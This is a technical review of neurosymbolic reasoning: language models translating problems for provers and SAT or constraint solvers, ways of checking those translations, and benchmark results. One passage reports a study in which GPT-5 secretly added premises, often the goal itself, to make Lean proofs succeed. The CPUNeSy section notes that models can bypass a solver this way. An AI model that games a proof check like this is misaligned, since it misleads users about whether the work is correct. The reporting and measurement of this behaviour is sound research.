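A whole-problem translation puts every premise into one file, so a single inconsistency makes the prover reject the whole file. Olausson and colleagues found that the most common error was using one name in incompatible ways. For example, a model may write Summer(July4), which makes "Summer" a property of dates, and then Loves(Alex, Summer), which makes it an object. Each formula is fine alone, but Prover9 rejects them together. About 38% of StarCoder+'s translations contained a syntax error, as did 24% of GPT-3.5's and 13% of GPT-4's.

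The risk of a translation error grows with the number of premises. If a model translates each premise acceptably 98% of the time, and errors are independent, it will translate all the premises acceptably in about 90% of problems with 5 premises and 70% of problems with 18.

Translations fail to run more often when the problems use more varied language. In Logic-LM, GPT-4's translations ran on 99% of ProofWriter problems, whose sentences a generator produced from a few patterns. They ran on 80% of FOLIO problems and 33% of the law school questions, so Logic-LM answered the other two thirds of the law school questions by ordinary step-by-step reasoning, without the solver.

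Using error messages to repair translations does more to make them run than to make them correct. Up to three rounds of repair raised the share of GPT-4's FOLIO translations that ran from 79.9% to 85.8%, but accuracy on those that ran stayed about the same (80.4% before, 79.9% after) because an error message shows only that a formula is malformed.

### Translating one step at a time

*Prove What You Can* (Canoğlu and Qara, 2026) lets the model reason first and uses the prover to check and extend its work. The model writes a list of deductions, naming the premises or earlier deductions that support each one, and ends with a verdict of true, false or uncertain. The system then translates each deduction separately, along with its supports, and Prover9 checks whether it follows from them. The system drops only the deductions that fail to translate or that Prover9 can't prove.

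A verdict of "true" or "false" is final. If the verdict is "uncertain", Prover9 tries to prove the conclusion, and then its negation, from the premises and the remaining deductions.

This rule fits how models fail. On problems whose correct answer was true or false, the models gave the opposite answer at most 3.1% of the time, but they answered "uncertain" on 19% of such problems in ProofWriter, 20% in FOLIO and 47% in ProverQA, whose problems each take six to nine deductions. In one ProofWriter problem, the premises say that Bob is cold and red, and the question is whether he is green. Grok 4.3 deduced that Bob is smart, because cold people are smart, and then stopped, stating that nothing connected Bob to being green. Prover9 found the proof, which applies four more rules to show that Bob is furry, big, kind and therefore not green.

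Canoğlu and Qara tested five models: DeepSeek V4 Flash, GPT-5 Nano, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Grok 4.3 and Qwen 3.5 Flash. They also reran Logic-LM, LINC and CLOVER, a 2025 system that translates sentences piece by piece and uses Z3 to compare candidate formulas. LINC and their own method, which translates the whole problem, used Prover9 on every dataset. Logic-LM used Prover9 on FOLIO and ProverQA and Pyke on the other two datasets. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over the five models.

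| Benchmark | Step by step | Logic-LM | LINC | CLOVER | Whole-problem translation | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FOLIO | 80.9 | 83.1 | 78.0 | 76.0 | 77.5 | 88.4 |
| ProverQA | 65.0 | 73.9 | 64.8 | 72.6 | 71.5 | 78.8 |
| ProofWriter | 87.0 | 81.6 | 96.4 | 93.6 | 97.2 | 96.8 |
| PrOntoQA | 99.5 | 97.8 | 100.0 | 99.9 | 100.0 | 100.0 |

The hybrid beat Logic-LM by about five points on the two harder benchmarks. That lead is statistically significant when averaged over the five models, but after correction for multiple tests it is significant in only one of the ten individual comparisons. Whole-problem translation did slightly better on ProofWriter, and PrOntoQA is too easy to separate the methods.

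Most of the hybrid's gain came from running the prover on the problems the model had left open. On ProverQA, the model's own verdicts scored 65.0%. Running Prover9 on the "uncertain" cases with only the premises raised the score to 77.0%, and adding the model's checked deductions raised it to 78.8%. On FOLIO, the three scores were 82.3%, 86.9% and 88.4%. Adding all the model's deductions without checking them gave 77.0% on ProverQA, the same as the premises alone, and 85.2% on FOLIO, which was worse than the premises alone.

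Accuracy on FOLIO also depended on which problems a system translated. With the same models and prover, translating every problem scored 77.5%, and translating only the ones the model was unsure about scored 86.9%. When only those problems are translated, a failed translation leaves the answer as "uncertain", and the problems the model solved confidently are unaffected. Letting the prover overrule confident answers too made almost no difference. It overturned 13 of 2,500, and more of those 13 had been right than wrong.

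Across all benchmarks, the prover's retries corrected 326 answers and spoiled 19.

### What the model may write into the solver's state

A solver derives conclusions from whatever premises it receives, so a model can bypass the solver's reasoning by writing the conclusion in as a premise. *CPUNeSy* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) restricts what a model may add. For example, a contract's rules may say that a late notice without a waiver is a breach, and that a breach permits termination. The model may write that the notice was late and that there was no waiver, if the text supports both. It may not write that there was a breach or that termination is allowed, because only the solver can add those conclusions, by applying the rules.

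The system also translates the question twice and answers only if both versions lead to the same result. On contract questions, another model call checks each fact that contributed to the answer against the source text. The system declines to answer if any check fails.

Li and colleagues measured these parts separately on 240 legal questions that need two to four deductions. In half of them, a link in the middle of the chain is missing, so the conclusion doesn't follow.

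| Method | All questions | Questions with a missing link |
|---|---|---|
| Step by step | 84.6% | 69.2% |
| With the relevant rules retrieved | 87.9% | 75.8% |
| Logic-LM | 83.3% | 68.3% |
| Solver on one translation | 98.8% | 99.2% |
| Full system | 97.1% | 98.3% |

Nearly all of the improvement came from the solver. Adding the restrictions and double translation lowered the score slightly, though the difference could be due to chance, and the full system was correct on all 233 questions it answered. The model-only baselines still scored below 80% on the questions with a missing link when rerun with two to three times the reasoning budget.

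In these runs, an instruction in the prompt was the only thing limiting the model to the permitted facts. Li and colleagues later tested the barrier itself by inserting forbidden conclusions into the recorded translations.

The extra checks matter more on ContractNLI, which asks whether real contracts support given statements. With a DeepSeek model, checking facts against the source removed 63 of the 252 wrong answers that had survived double translation, but also 51 correct ones. With Seed, another model, it removed 8 of 128 wrong answers and 14 correct ones. The check is worthwhile only if a wrong answer is worse than no answer.

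The solver's advantage was also much smaller on ContractNLI. With every refusal counted as an error, the full system scored 81.4% with Seed and 70.9% with DeepSeek, while step-by-step reasoning scored 79.6% and 79.9%. Letting the model answer the refused questions raised the system's scores to 84.9% and 83.3%. Among the older pipelines, Logic-LM scored 0.0% with both models, and LINC scored 16.0% and 0.2%. Logic-LM probably produced a usable translation rarely if ever, so its score is weak evidence about translation in general.

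The gain depended on the model too. On the legal questions, the full system beat the best model-only baseline by 9 points with K3, but it was 8 points worse with DeepSeek and with Qwen2.5-72B. Those two models tended to make the same mistake in both translations, and comparing the translations can't catch that.

### Solvers as tools

A system can also give the model a language or set of tools that makes malformed translations less likely.

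*Logic.py* (Kesseli, O'Hearn and Cabral, 2025) introduces a small language that looks like Python and has built-in forms for common constraints. In the house puzzle, the declaration `Unique[Domain[int, range(1, 4)]]` would limit house numbers to 1 through 3 and require each person to have a different one. The model first writes a data structure for the solution, then a function that checks whether a proposed solution satisfies every clue. A converter translates both into C, and CBMC, a tool for finding bugs in C programs, turns the C code into a formula for a SAT or SMT solver. If the code has a syntax error or the encoded clues contradict each other, the system starts over without telling the model what went wrong.

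Kesseli and colleagues tested Logic.py on 1,000 logic grid puzzles, in which clues determine who lives in which house, with which job, pet or phone. Llama 3.1 70B solved 24.9% of them alone and 91.4% with Logic.py. *ZebraLogic* (2025), the paper that introduced these puzzles, reported that accuracy falls steeply as the puzzles grow and that using larger models helps little. A puzzle with N houses and M characteristics has (N!)ᴹ possible arrangements, which is about 332,000 for four houses and four characteristics and about 10¹⁷ for six of each.

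Skaisgiris, Pammer and colleagues (2026), in *From Natural Language to Exact Cover*, repeated the comparison with newer open models and a different kind of solver. An exact-cover solver receives a list of options and picks a set that covers every item exactly once, which suits puzzles where each house gets exactly one pet. Every puzzle has a single solution, so the number of solutions the solver finds helps check the translation. If it finds none, the model's constraints are too strict, and if it finds several, they are too loose. The system asks for a revision in either case. The table gives the percentage of puzzles solved with a 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.

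| Possible arrangements | Model alone | Logic-LM | Logic.py | Exact cover with revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 10³ | 98.4 | 25.9 | 82.5 | 96.6 |
| 10³ to 10⁶ | 71.1 | 26.4 | 72.5 | 96.8 |
| 10⁶ to 10¹⁰ | 6.5 | 24.0 | 65.5 | 83.0 |
| 10¹⁰ to 10¹⁸ | 0.0 | 25.5 | 41.0 | 51.5 |

The model did better alone than with any solver on the smallest puzzles. It solved none of the largest puzzles alone, while exact cover solved about half. The test exaggerates the model's weakness because it allowed only 4,096 tokens of output per call, too few to work through a large puzzle in writing. The Qwen3 version trained to reason at length scored 27.5% overall, far below the other versions, probably because it ran out of tokens.

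The MCP Solver gives the model more control. *Bridging Language Models and Symbolic Solvers via the Model Context Protocol* (Szeider, 2025) presented it at the SAT 2025 conference. The Model Context Protocol is an open standard from Anthropic for connecting language models to outside tools, so any compatible assistant can use the solver. A tutorial by Szeider (2026) in *Neurosymbolic AI* explains how it works. The model has six tools. Three add, replace or delete a single item, such as a variable declaration or a constraint, and the others show the current items, clear them or run the solver. The server checks every edit before applying it and rejects invalid items, returning the line and column of the error, so the encoding always stays well formed. The model can write for MiniZinc (a language for constraint problems), a SAT solver or Z3.

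An assistant was asked for the shortest tour of Austria's nine provincial capitals, starting in Vienna. It wrote the constraints in MiniZinc, called the solver and returned a 1,564 km route that the solver had proved optimal.

Szeider's measured results come from a later system, described in *CP-Agent* (2025), which replaces the specialised tools with one that runs Python. With this tool, Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved all 101 constraint problems stated in English, averaged over three runs. The best fixed workflow, which prompts the model directly and can't react to test results, solved about 70%. When 20-digit numbers overflowed in one arithmetic puzzle, the model rewrote the problem digit by digit with carries. Before the test, Szeider had clarified 31 ambiguous problem statements and corrected 19 reference solutions, which may explain part of the gap. Both methods translated the problems, so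 the comparison also measures the value of running and revising a translation, but it doesn't show how the model would do by reasoning in text.

### Has the advantage shrunk?

The best evidence comes from methods that researchers tested in both 2023 and 2026. The table shows how many percentage points each method scored above or below step-by-step reasoning by the same model or models.

| Method and benchmark | GPT-4, 2023 | Average of five models, 2026 |
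|---|---|---|
| LINC on ProofWriter | +26 | +9.4 |
| LINC on FOLIO | −2.8 | −2.9 |
| Logic-LM on ProofWriter | +11.6 | −5.4 |
| Logic-LM on FOLIO | +8.3 | +2.2 |
| Logic-LM on PrOntoQA | −15.6 | −1.7 |

Every earlier gain from translation fell, although the samples of problems differ between the two years except for LINC on FOLIO, where the 182 problems are the same. Logic-LM's loss on ProofWriter reflects its age more than any weakness of translation. Its original prompts often led recent models to answer the question directly instead of formalising it, so Canoğlu and Qara had to add instructions about the output format. Translating the same problems for Prover9 scored 97.2%, ten points above step-by-step reasoning.

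On ProofWriter, the remaining gain is mostly among the models that reason worst. GPT-5 Nano scored 96.0% when reasoning step by step and 98.7% with the hybrid, while Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite went from 72.9% to 95.1%. On ProverQA, which requires longer deductions, every model gained between 7 and 19 points.

So translation keeps its advantage when a problem needs many deductions or a large search and its sentences are still easy to translate, as in ProverQA, the legal questions with a missing link and the large grid puzzles. It helps little when the deduction is short, as in FOLIO, or when the text is hard to put into logic, as in contracts. In those cases it works better as a second method for questions the model leaves open.

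These comparisons are still biased toward the solver in two ways. First, the hybrid calls the model several times per problem, about once for each deduction, while the step-by-step baseline answers once. Li and colleagues' larger reasoning budgets address this for the legal questions, but not for ProverQA or the puzzles. Second, none of the 2026 comparisons included the strongest models of late 2026. The 2023 results and the ProofWriter scores suggest that those models would gain less from a solver on the same problems, so testing whether they still need one would require longer problems.

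## How often does the translated formula say what the problem says?

A solver guarantees its answer only for the formula it receives, so a mistranslated problem can get a wrong answer with a valid proof. The share of translations that run but are wrong ranges from about a third for small models on long sentences to probably a few percent for the strongest recent models on textbook mathematics.

### Three wrong formulas

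Suppose a sign reads "Only members may park here", and Dana is a member. It doesn't follow that Dana may park, since members might also need a permit. The right formula is Park(x) → Member(x), meaning that anyone who may park is a member. A translator can easily write the reverse, Member(x) → Park(x). From that and Member(Dana), the solver proves Park(Dana), because adding ¬Park(Dana) leaves no satisfying assignment.

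Ana, Ben and Cy own a cat, a dog and a fish. Ben owns the fish, and Ana doesn't own the dog. Who owns the dog? A reader assumes that each person owns one pet, and answers Cy. A language model that translates the puzzle using a true/false variable for each pair of person and pet has to include that assumption in the formula. Otherwise the solver can satisfy the formula by giving all three pets to Ben, so "Cy owns the dog" no longer follows.

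*Know Your Limits* (Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on real contracts. The models were most accurate when they reasoned over formulas themselves, but they misread some formulas and added assumptions that the contracts did not state.

A shop closes on Sundays but opens every day in December. A sentence-by-sentence translation gives Sunday → ¬Open and December → Open. These two rules are satisfiable together, but adding the facts that today is a Sunday and the month is December makes the premises unsatisfiable, because Open would have to be both true and false. They remain unsatisfiable when a negated goal is added, so the solver will "prove" any goal, including both that the shop is open and that it is closed.

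### Running and being right

*FOL-Proof* (Clark and Katz, 2026) tested three small open models, with about 4 to 7 billion parameters, by having each translate 1,000 long sentences from the LongFaithCheck benchmark. Of the 3,000 translations, 1,712 (57%) were well formed and 692 (23%) had the right meaning. On three benchmarks with simpler sentences, 66% to 74% had the right meaning.

A stronger system showed a similar gap on harder text. In *Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues, 2026), an agent built on GPT-5.2 translated 227 statements from university textbooks into Lean, and could search and read Lean's error messages as it worked. Its translations compiled for 87.2% of the statements, but GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, acting as judges, both accepted them as faithful for only 57.7%. Human reviewers examined all 67 translations that compiled but failed this test, and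 a majority of them confirmed 54 as real errors, so at least 24% of the statements had a translation that compiled but was wrong. Lean's error messages accounted for most of the gain in compilation, but the judges rejected nearly half of the translations gained, a weakness that Logic-LM's repairs shared.

Newer models have closed most of this gap. When GPT-5.2 was the only judge, 21% of its own one-shot translations passed, compared with 83% for each of GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. GPT-5.2 rejected 54 translations from the two newer models that compiled, but other models reviewed them and found real errors in only 4. Some accepted translations are probably wrong too, since an expert who checked 70 accepted outputs of the older agent found that 3 were unfaithful.

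A proof can also succeed because the model changed the premises. Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut (2026), in *Do LLMs Game Formalization?*, asked GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 to write the premises and goal in Lean, then prove the goal in a separate step without altering either. GPT-5 added premises during the proof in 107 of 909 runs. In 59 of the 105 cases that the researchers classified, the added premise was the goal itself. Comparing the two versions of the file reveals added premises but not errors in the original translation, which were the more common kind of error for DeepSeek-R1. In one problem, DeepSeek-R1 translated "a design by Max" as a design that Max adores, and the model grading the translations missed the error. Both models rarely forced a proof when they wrote the premises and the proof together.

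Measured accuracy depends on which translations count as correct. "Every student read a book" can mean that each student read some book or that there is one book they all read, and both translations are acceptable even though the formulas are not equivalent. Clark and Katz cite an audit of translation datasets in which up to 48% of the sentences had more than one legitimate reading, so a test that accepts only one formula understates accuracy. *Do LLMs Really Struggle at NL-FOL Translation?* (2025) also argues that flawed datasets and test protocols in two large evaluations may misrepresent what models can do.

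### The same problem in other words

Most logic benchmarks use the same word for the same thing throughout, unlike ordinary writing. If one premise is that every student has a library card and another is that Eve is a pupil, a model may write Student(x) → Card(x) and Pupil(Eve). A solver can run these formulas, but it can't prove from them that Eve has a card.

Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLMs Stable Formal Logic Translators in Logical Reasoning Across Linguistically Diversified Texts?*, built SoLT, a test of this problem, from five existing benchmarks. A program finds repeated expressions in a problem and collects synonyms, paraphrases and rewritten sentences to replace them. It discards any sentence whose meaning has changed, as measured by an embedding model, which turns sentences into vectors that can be compared. A language model then assembles a version of the problem that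 repeats as few expressions as possible. Annotators gave the rewritten benchmarks average scores between 4.3 and 4.9 out of 5 for preserving the meaning, reasoning and answer.

The table gives the percentage of problems answered correctly after translation and solving, averaged over six tasks (the five benchmarks, one of which was run on two solvers).

| Model | Original wording | Reworded | Reworded, with a table of concepts |
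|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 72.0 | 36.5 | 56.1 |
| GPT-4 | 87.7 | 57.5 | 80.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 86.3 | 48.8 | 80.1 |

The paper's summary reports a fall from 0.51 to 0.24. Both figures are lower than the averages for these models, but the drop is similar. For GPT-4, the share of translations that failed to parse or run barely changed on most tasks, while the share that ran and gave a wrong answer rose sharply. Telling the models to use one symbol per concept, with examples, made no significant difference. Having the model keep an explicit table of which expressions mean the same thing, and update it as it translated, did help, as the last column shows.

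The rewritten text repeats words less than most authors do, so the drop is probably larger than it would be on ordinary text. The models date from 2022 to 2024, and newer ones may handle synonyms better.

### What each check misses

The simplest check is to run the solver on the premises without the goal. If they are unsatisfiable, any proof from them is worthless. The check has to include the facts of each question, because some rules conflict only in particular cases, as the shop's two rules do on a Sunday in December. A related test is to try to prove both the conclusion and its negation. When Kim and colleagues did this on 203 problems from FOLIO, both proofs succeeded on 7 to 11 of them, depending on the model and prompt. Seven problems had contradictory premises in the original English. The test doesn't catch a formula that is consistent but wrong, such as the reversed parking rule.

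A system can also sample several translations and keep a formula from the largest group of equivalent ones. To compare formulas φ and ψ, the solver looks for an assignment that satisfies ¬(φ ↔ ψ). Any such assignment describes a situation in which they disagree, such as a member who may not park, and if none exists, the formulas are equivalent. This works only if the translations use the same predicates or a program can match their names.

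Comparing samples removes random slips but not a mistake that most samples share. In the CPUNeSy paper, Li and colleagues derived a bound on the error rate of majority voting. Suppose the samples lean towards the same wrong answer on a share β of questions, and on the rest each sample is right with probability at least 1/2 + δ. With k independent samples, the error rate is at most β + e^(−2kδ²). The second term shrinks as k grows, but β stays the same. If the model consistently misreads 10% of the questions, the error rate settles near 10% however many samples the system takes.

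*Safe Autoformalization* (Acar and Goldweber, 2026) tested the largest-group rule on 20 security requirements for Amazon's cloud. In 5 cases, experts judged the formula it chose unsafe because the formula allowed something the requirement forbids. Similarly, a program specification that is too weak lets faulty programs pass.

An alternative method has the solver order candidate formulas by strength. For the requirement that all requests to a payment service must be authenticated, a strong candidate demands mutual TLS, in which client and server both present certificates. A weaker one accepts any valid credential. Starting from a strong candidate, a language model decides whether the extra situations that the next weaker one allows still meet the requirement, and the search stops when they don't. If the model wrongly refuses a step, the result is too strict but still safe. This method was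 safe in all 20 cases. When the same model judged each candidate as a whole, without the ordering, it was unsafe in 5 cases and rejected every candidate in another 6. On 152 further requirements, a partial manual check found 3 unsafe choices by the ordered method, so it depends on the model judging correctly.

Translating a formula back into prose makes it possible to check it without formalising the original text a second time. In *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett (2026) used a language model to formalise 227 rules from Texas traffic and wildlife law, turn each formula back into English and formalise that English. They then used Z3 to compare the two formulas. With Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, 45% to 67% of the rules passed at first. Repairing the step that the model identified as faulty raised this to between 79% and 86%. One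 of the researchers reviewed 25 rules blind and found that 13 of the 14 that passed were faithful and one had a minor flaw. Of the 11 that failed, 8 were also faithful, so the check raises many false alarms.

The round-trip check also misses a large class of errors made in the first translation. If that translation reverses the parking rule, the English version becomes "All members may park here", which translates back into the same wrong formula. The two formulas agree, so the rule passes. The check misses a condition lost in the first translation for the same reason. Clark and Katz measured this by making a single change to correct formulas, such as reversing an implication, removing a negation or swapping a quantifier. Each cell in the table gives the share of correct formulas accepted, then the share of altered formulas rejected.

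| Check | ProofWriter | PrOntoQA | LongFaithCheck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formula to English and back | 90% / 22% | 94% / 16% | 1% / 99% |
| One small model as judge | 80% / 98% | 95% / 98% | 99% / 50% |
| Majority of three small models | 99% / 61% | 97% / 65% | 100% / 27% |
| Readings from a hand-written grammar | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% |

The last row is Clark and Katz's own method. Without using a language model, a parser with a hand-written English grammar derives every reading of the sentence it can, and Z3 checks whether the formula is equivalent to one of them. If the parser can't cover the sentence, the method abstains, as it did on 22% of the correct ProofWriter formulas outside this test. When every premise had to be approved, all the answers were correct, but only 26% of ProofWriter questions got an answer. Clark and Katz fitted the conversion rules to each benchmark's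 conventions, so these scores are weak evidence of how well the method would work on contracts or news articles.

A formula can be tested like software, by running it on situations with known answers, such as a member without a permit who may not park. That case catches the reversed rule, but a non-member who may not park would not, because that case fits both the right formula and the reversed one. Raza and Milic-Frayling (2025), in *Instantiation-Based Formalization of Logical Reasoning Tasks Using Language Models and Logical Solvers*, automated this by having the model write concrete examples for the solver to check against the formula. They report near-perfect precision on the problems that passed. But a model that misreads a sentence may repeat the mistake in both the formula and the examples.

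### Amazon's policy checker

Amazon Web Services combines several of these checks in a product called Automated Reasoning checks, which tests a chatbot's answers against a company's written policy. Bayless, Buliani and colleagues (2025) claimed a soundness above 99% in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*. An, Bayless and colleagues give the details in a fuller version under the same title.

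A language model translates the policy into SMT-LIB rules once, and people can then inspect, test and correct them. For each answer, three separate model calls each translate the facts and the claim. By default, the system approves a claim only if all three translations support the same reading and the solver proves the claim from the facts and the rules. Otherwise it gives a reason, such as that the claim contradicts the policy or that the translations disagree. If the claim could be true or false, it describes one situation where the claim holds and one where it doesn't. In one example, a chatbot told a senior visitor that $35.40 was not enough to enter a park. Claude Opus 4.1 agreed, but the solver found that buying $15 of credit for $9 brought the total down to $35.34.

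In logic, a sound system never proves a false statement. Amazon instead defines soundness as one minus the share of all decisions that are wrong approvals, so a checker that approved nothing would score 100%. The researchers tested 563 question-and-answer pairs about policy documents, three times each. They created most of the wrong answers by removing a condition, negating a claim or merging contradictory answers. Nobody corrected the translated policies. The table covers all 1,689 decisions, 1,131 of them on valid answers.

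| Method | Soundness | Valid answers approved | Wrong approvals | Share of approvals that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, three translations agree | 99.4% | 169 (14.9%) | 10 | 5.6% |
| Amazon, one translation | 98.4% | 317 (28.0%) | 27 | 7.8% |
| Model as judge, three votes agree | 98.2% | 366 (32.4%) | 30 | 7.6% |
| LINC | 99.9% | 75 (6.6%) | 1 | 1.3% |

The system did not approve the answer in 1,510 decisions (89%), and in 962 of those the answer was valid. These counts include both answers it judged wrong and answers it left undecided. Requiring agreement removed almost two thirds of the wrong approvals, but also nearly half of the correct ones. The system had a modest advantage over three votes from a model without a solver. About one in 18 of its approvals was wrong, compared with one in 13 for voting, but voting approved more than twice as many valid answers. Amazon's defence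 is that an unapproved answer can go to a person or back to the chatbot for revision. On policies from six businesses, three rounds of revision raised the share of answers the system approved from 9% to 46%.

Correcting the rules by hand also helped. On 62 questions about Ryanair's refund policy, it raised the share of valid answers approved from 25% to 45.5% and removed both wrong approvals. The work took several hours, and only about a third of the questions were kept out of the correction process. It exposed the same kind of contradiction as in the example of the shop in December. A general rule denied refunds to passengers who missed a flight that operated, while a later one granted them to passengers denied boarding. It also exposed an ambiguity in the policy itself, which offers a refund for delays of at least five hours without making clear whether passengers who took the delayed flight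 can claim it. No check on the translation can settle that, so the company has to decide.

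## Can a language model steer the search on a single SAT problem?

Even when a formula encodes a problem exactly, a solver may take days to settle it, and the time depends heavily on which variables the solver guesses first. A language model is far too slow to make all of those guesses. It is more likely to help with choices made once, or at most a few hundred times, per problem, such as adding a constraint, splitting the formula for parallel solving or rewriting the formula.

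### The cost of asking at every branch

Suppose a CDCL solver makes 10,000 guesses a second, a plausible rate on a small formula, and a language model takes two seconds to choose a variable. Each of the model's guesses must then save more than 20,000 of the solver's own to shorten the search. Under the SAT Competition's limit of 5,000 seconds, a solver that asked the model at every branch would make at most 2,500 guesses, which it could make in a quarter of a second without the model. With a reasoning model that wrote for a minute each time, the solver would make at most 83 guesses.

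The model also has to read the formula, which changes with every guess. *Learning How to Cube* (Erata, Kouteili et al., 2026) used only formulas with at most 600 variables and 1,000 clauses so that they would fit in a model's input, while industrial formulas can have millions of variables. A model that writes a branching rule in advance, as ordinary code, avoids both problems.

Researchers first tried kinds of learning that need less computation than language models. According to *SC-Square* (2022), MapleSAT was the first solver to outperform the VSIDS heuristic, using learning-rate branching, a simple form of reinforcement learning. NeuroSAT (2018) showed that a graph neural network, which passes messages between the variables and clauses of a formula, can learn to recognise satisfiable formulas. NeuroCore (2019) used such a network to predict which variables belong to a contradictory subset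 of the clauses, and steered a CDCL solver towards them. The network in *Learning from Algorithm Feedback* (2025) runs only once per formula, before the search begins.

A graph network must treat two variables alike if their surroundings in the formula look the same, even when every solution gives them different values. In *On the Expressive Power of GNNs for Boolean Satisfiability* (2026), only 234 of 448 satisfiable competition formulas had a solution that such a network could express. This limit matters less when the network only suggests guesses, since the solver can still give the two variables different values.

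In *LangSAT* (Pan, Walter and colleagues, 2025), the language model only translates English sentences into clauses, and a trained policy picks the branches. On 200 satisfiable formulas with 20 variables and 91 clauses, both the policy and a VSIDS baseline took a median of 1.02 seconds. The policy was faster on about 53% of the formulas, which could be chance. An ordinary solver finishes a formula of this size in a few milliseconds, so nearly all of the measured time was probably overhead. The policy has 40 possible actions, one for each variable and truth value, so it can't run on formulas with more than 20 variables.

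### Splitting a formula for parallel solving

Cube-and-conquer splits a hard formula into subproblems that different machines can solve. It picks a variable, sets it true in one subproblem and false in the other, and may split each of them again. The list of fixed literals that defines a subproblem is called a cube. The original formula is unsatisfiable only if every subproblem is. The splitting variable should simplify both subproblems, because otherwise one remains nearly as hard as the original. There are far fewer splits than branching decisions in the solver, and each split comes before seconds or hours of solving, so a slow but good way of choosing variables could save time overall.

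Erata and colleagues tested this on 100 formulas from past SAT competitions, half of them satisfiable. After each split, the solver Glucose had five seconds to solve each of the two parts, and any part it did not finish was split again, with a limit of 30 minutes per formula. They ran every method five times.

| What chooses the split | Solved per run | Solved in at least one of five runs | Share of time spent choosing |
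|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaMapleSAT | 56.0 | 56 | 14.0% |
| A splitting rule from Z3 | 51.6 | 53 | 3.5% |
| Qwen3-4B, trained for splitting | 47.4 | 53 | 9.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 46.8 | 50 | 46.4% |
| Random choice | 45.6 | 52 | 2.7% |
| Qwen3-4B, untrained | 42.8 | 46 | 39.5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 42.8 | 47 | 51.2% |

Claude Sonnet 4 did about as well as random choice and spent nearly half its time choosing. Newer models may choose better, but they would also have to make up for the time spent choosing. AlphaMapleSAT, which does not use a language model, runs a small search over candidate variables before each split and chooses based on how many other values each one forces.

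The reasons the models gave help explain the weak results. In 73.5% of the 388 explanations that Erata and colleagues classified, the model cited how often a variable occurs. But in the median test formula, 99% of the variables tie for most frequent, so counting occurrences barely narrows the choice.

Training helped a small model. At each of many partly solved formulas, the researchers tried up to six variables and scored both halves of each split. They counted the values that the split forced (u) and the clauses it eliminated (e), then ran a solver for one second and counted its guesses (d) and conflicts (c). With a small constant ε, the score of a half is

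R = log(1 + ε + u + e) / log(1 + ε + u + e + d + c),

which is 1 if the half is solved at once and falls towards 0 as it gets harder. The score of the split is R₁R₂ + R₁ + R₂, where the product favours balanced splits. If u + e is 99 on both sides, and one half takes 900 guesses and conflicts and the other 9,900, the halves score about 0.67 and 0.5 and the split scores 1.5.

Training Qwen3-4B on 4,332 decisions by the larger GPT-OSS-120B raised its result from 42.8 to 46.0 formulas solved per run. Further training to prefer the best-scoring candidate split to the worst raised the result to 47.4. Over five runs, the trained model solved as many formulas as the Z3 rule because its choices varied more from run to run. Random choices also vary, and combining them with the Z3 rule solved nearly as many formulas as combining the trained model with it. One run of the Z3 rule plus one run of the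 trained model solved 52.96 formulas on average, compared with 52.80 for the Z3 rule plus random choice.

Glucose without splitting outperformed all of these methods. It solved about 58 of the 100 formulas within 1,000 seconds, more than AlphaMapleSAT solved in 1,800. Erata and colleagues solved the pieces one after another, so their test doesn't measure the parallel speed-up that splitting is meant to provide. It does compare ways of choosing a split, and the language models did worse than rules that take a few lines of code.

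### Adding constraints to narrow the search

A streamliner is an extra constraint that confines the search to a small, promising part of the space. As with any guessed assumption, a "satisfiable" answer also holds for the original problem, but an "unsatisfiable" one may not, because the original may have solutions outside that part.

In *Generating Streamlining Constraints with Large Language Models*, Voboril, Peruvemba Ramaswamy and Szeider (2024) had GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet propose streamliners for seven problems written in the constraint language MiniZinc. The solver was Chuffed, which learns clauses from conflicts much as a SAT solver does. For ten minutes, the system requested constraints and tested them on 15 easy instances, discarding any that caused errors or ran out of time on all of them. It then ran the best three alongside the original model on instances that the original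 took between ten minutes and two hours to solve, and stopped when any of the four found a solution.

Some runs cut the solving time by 98% or more on three of the problems: scheduling cars on an assembly line, grouping golfers so that no pair meets twice, and a colouring problem. The gain was small on a design problem whose model already contained symmetry-breaking constraints, which remove interchangeable copies of the same solution. Renaming the variables to disguise a problem as a different one made little difference, so the language models were probably not just recalling published streamliners, but replacing the names with meaningless ones reduced the gains.

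Some of the best suggestions were constraints that every solution already satisfies, so adding them never changes whether an instance is satisfiable. In the colouring problem, one such constraint required the sizes of the colour classes to add up to the number of vertices. The version with this constraint was the fastest on 98% of the instances, because the solver could use the total to rule out partial colourings earlier. Other suggestions could remove every solution. For a card game, one streamliner fixed the 26th entry of the solution to 26. It made 32% of the instances unsatisfiable but was the fastest version on 60%.

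The comparison favours the streamliners in several ways. They ran with four processes against one for the original model, which could account for a saving of up to 75% if the work divided perfectly. A saving of 98% is well beyond that, but attributing smaller savings to the streamliners would require a control that runs the original model with four different settings. Voboril and colleagues had also removed the symmetry-breaking constraints from two of the models, so some of the gain came from restoring them. The main figures leave out the ten minutes spent generating constraints, and including them removes much of the gain on instances that take less than 20 minutes. Every test instance was satisfiable, so the results don't show whether streamliners help prove that no solution exists.

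In a follow-up, *Streamliners for Answer Set Programming*, Voboril, Gebser and colleagues (2026) applied the method to another language for search problems and reported virtual best speed-ups of up to four or five times.

A language model can also rewrite the whole problem description. In *Improving Constraint Models with LLM Agents*, Voboril and Szeider (2026) gave an agent running GPT-5.6 Sol a constraint model and three small instances. They asked it for five valid alternatives, from which it chose one. Across 15 optimisation problems with a 60-second limit, the solver found a better solution with the chosen version than with the original in 1,028 of 1,500 comparisons. The original models again had no symmetry-breaking constraints. On a knapsack problem whose standard formulation left little to improve, the new version did not do better in any of the 100 comparisons.

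Five independent rewrites did about as well as the agent. A single rewrite from the same model improved 64 of 150 instances. Keeping the best of five independent rewrites, judged on the training instances, improved 101. The agent, which could read the test results and repair its mistakes, improved 102.8 on average.

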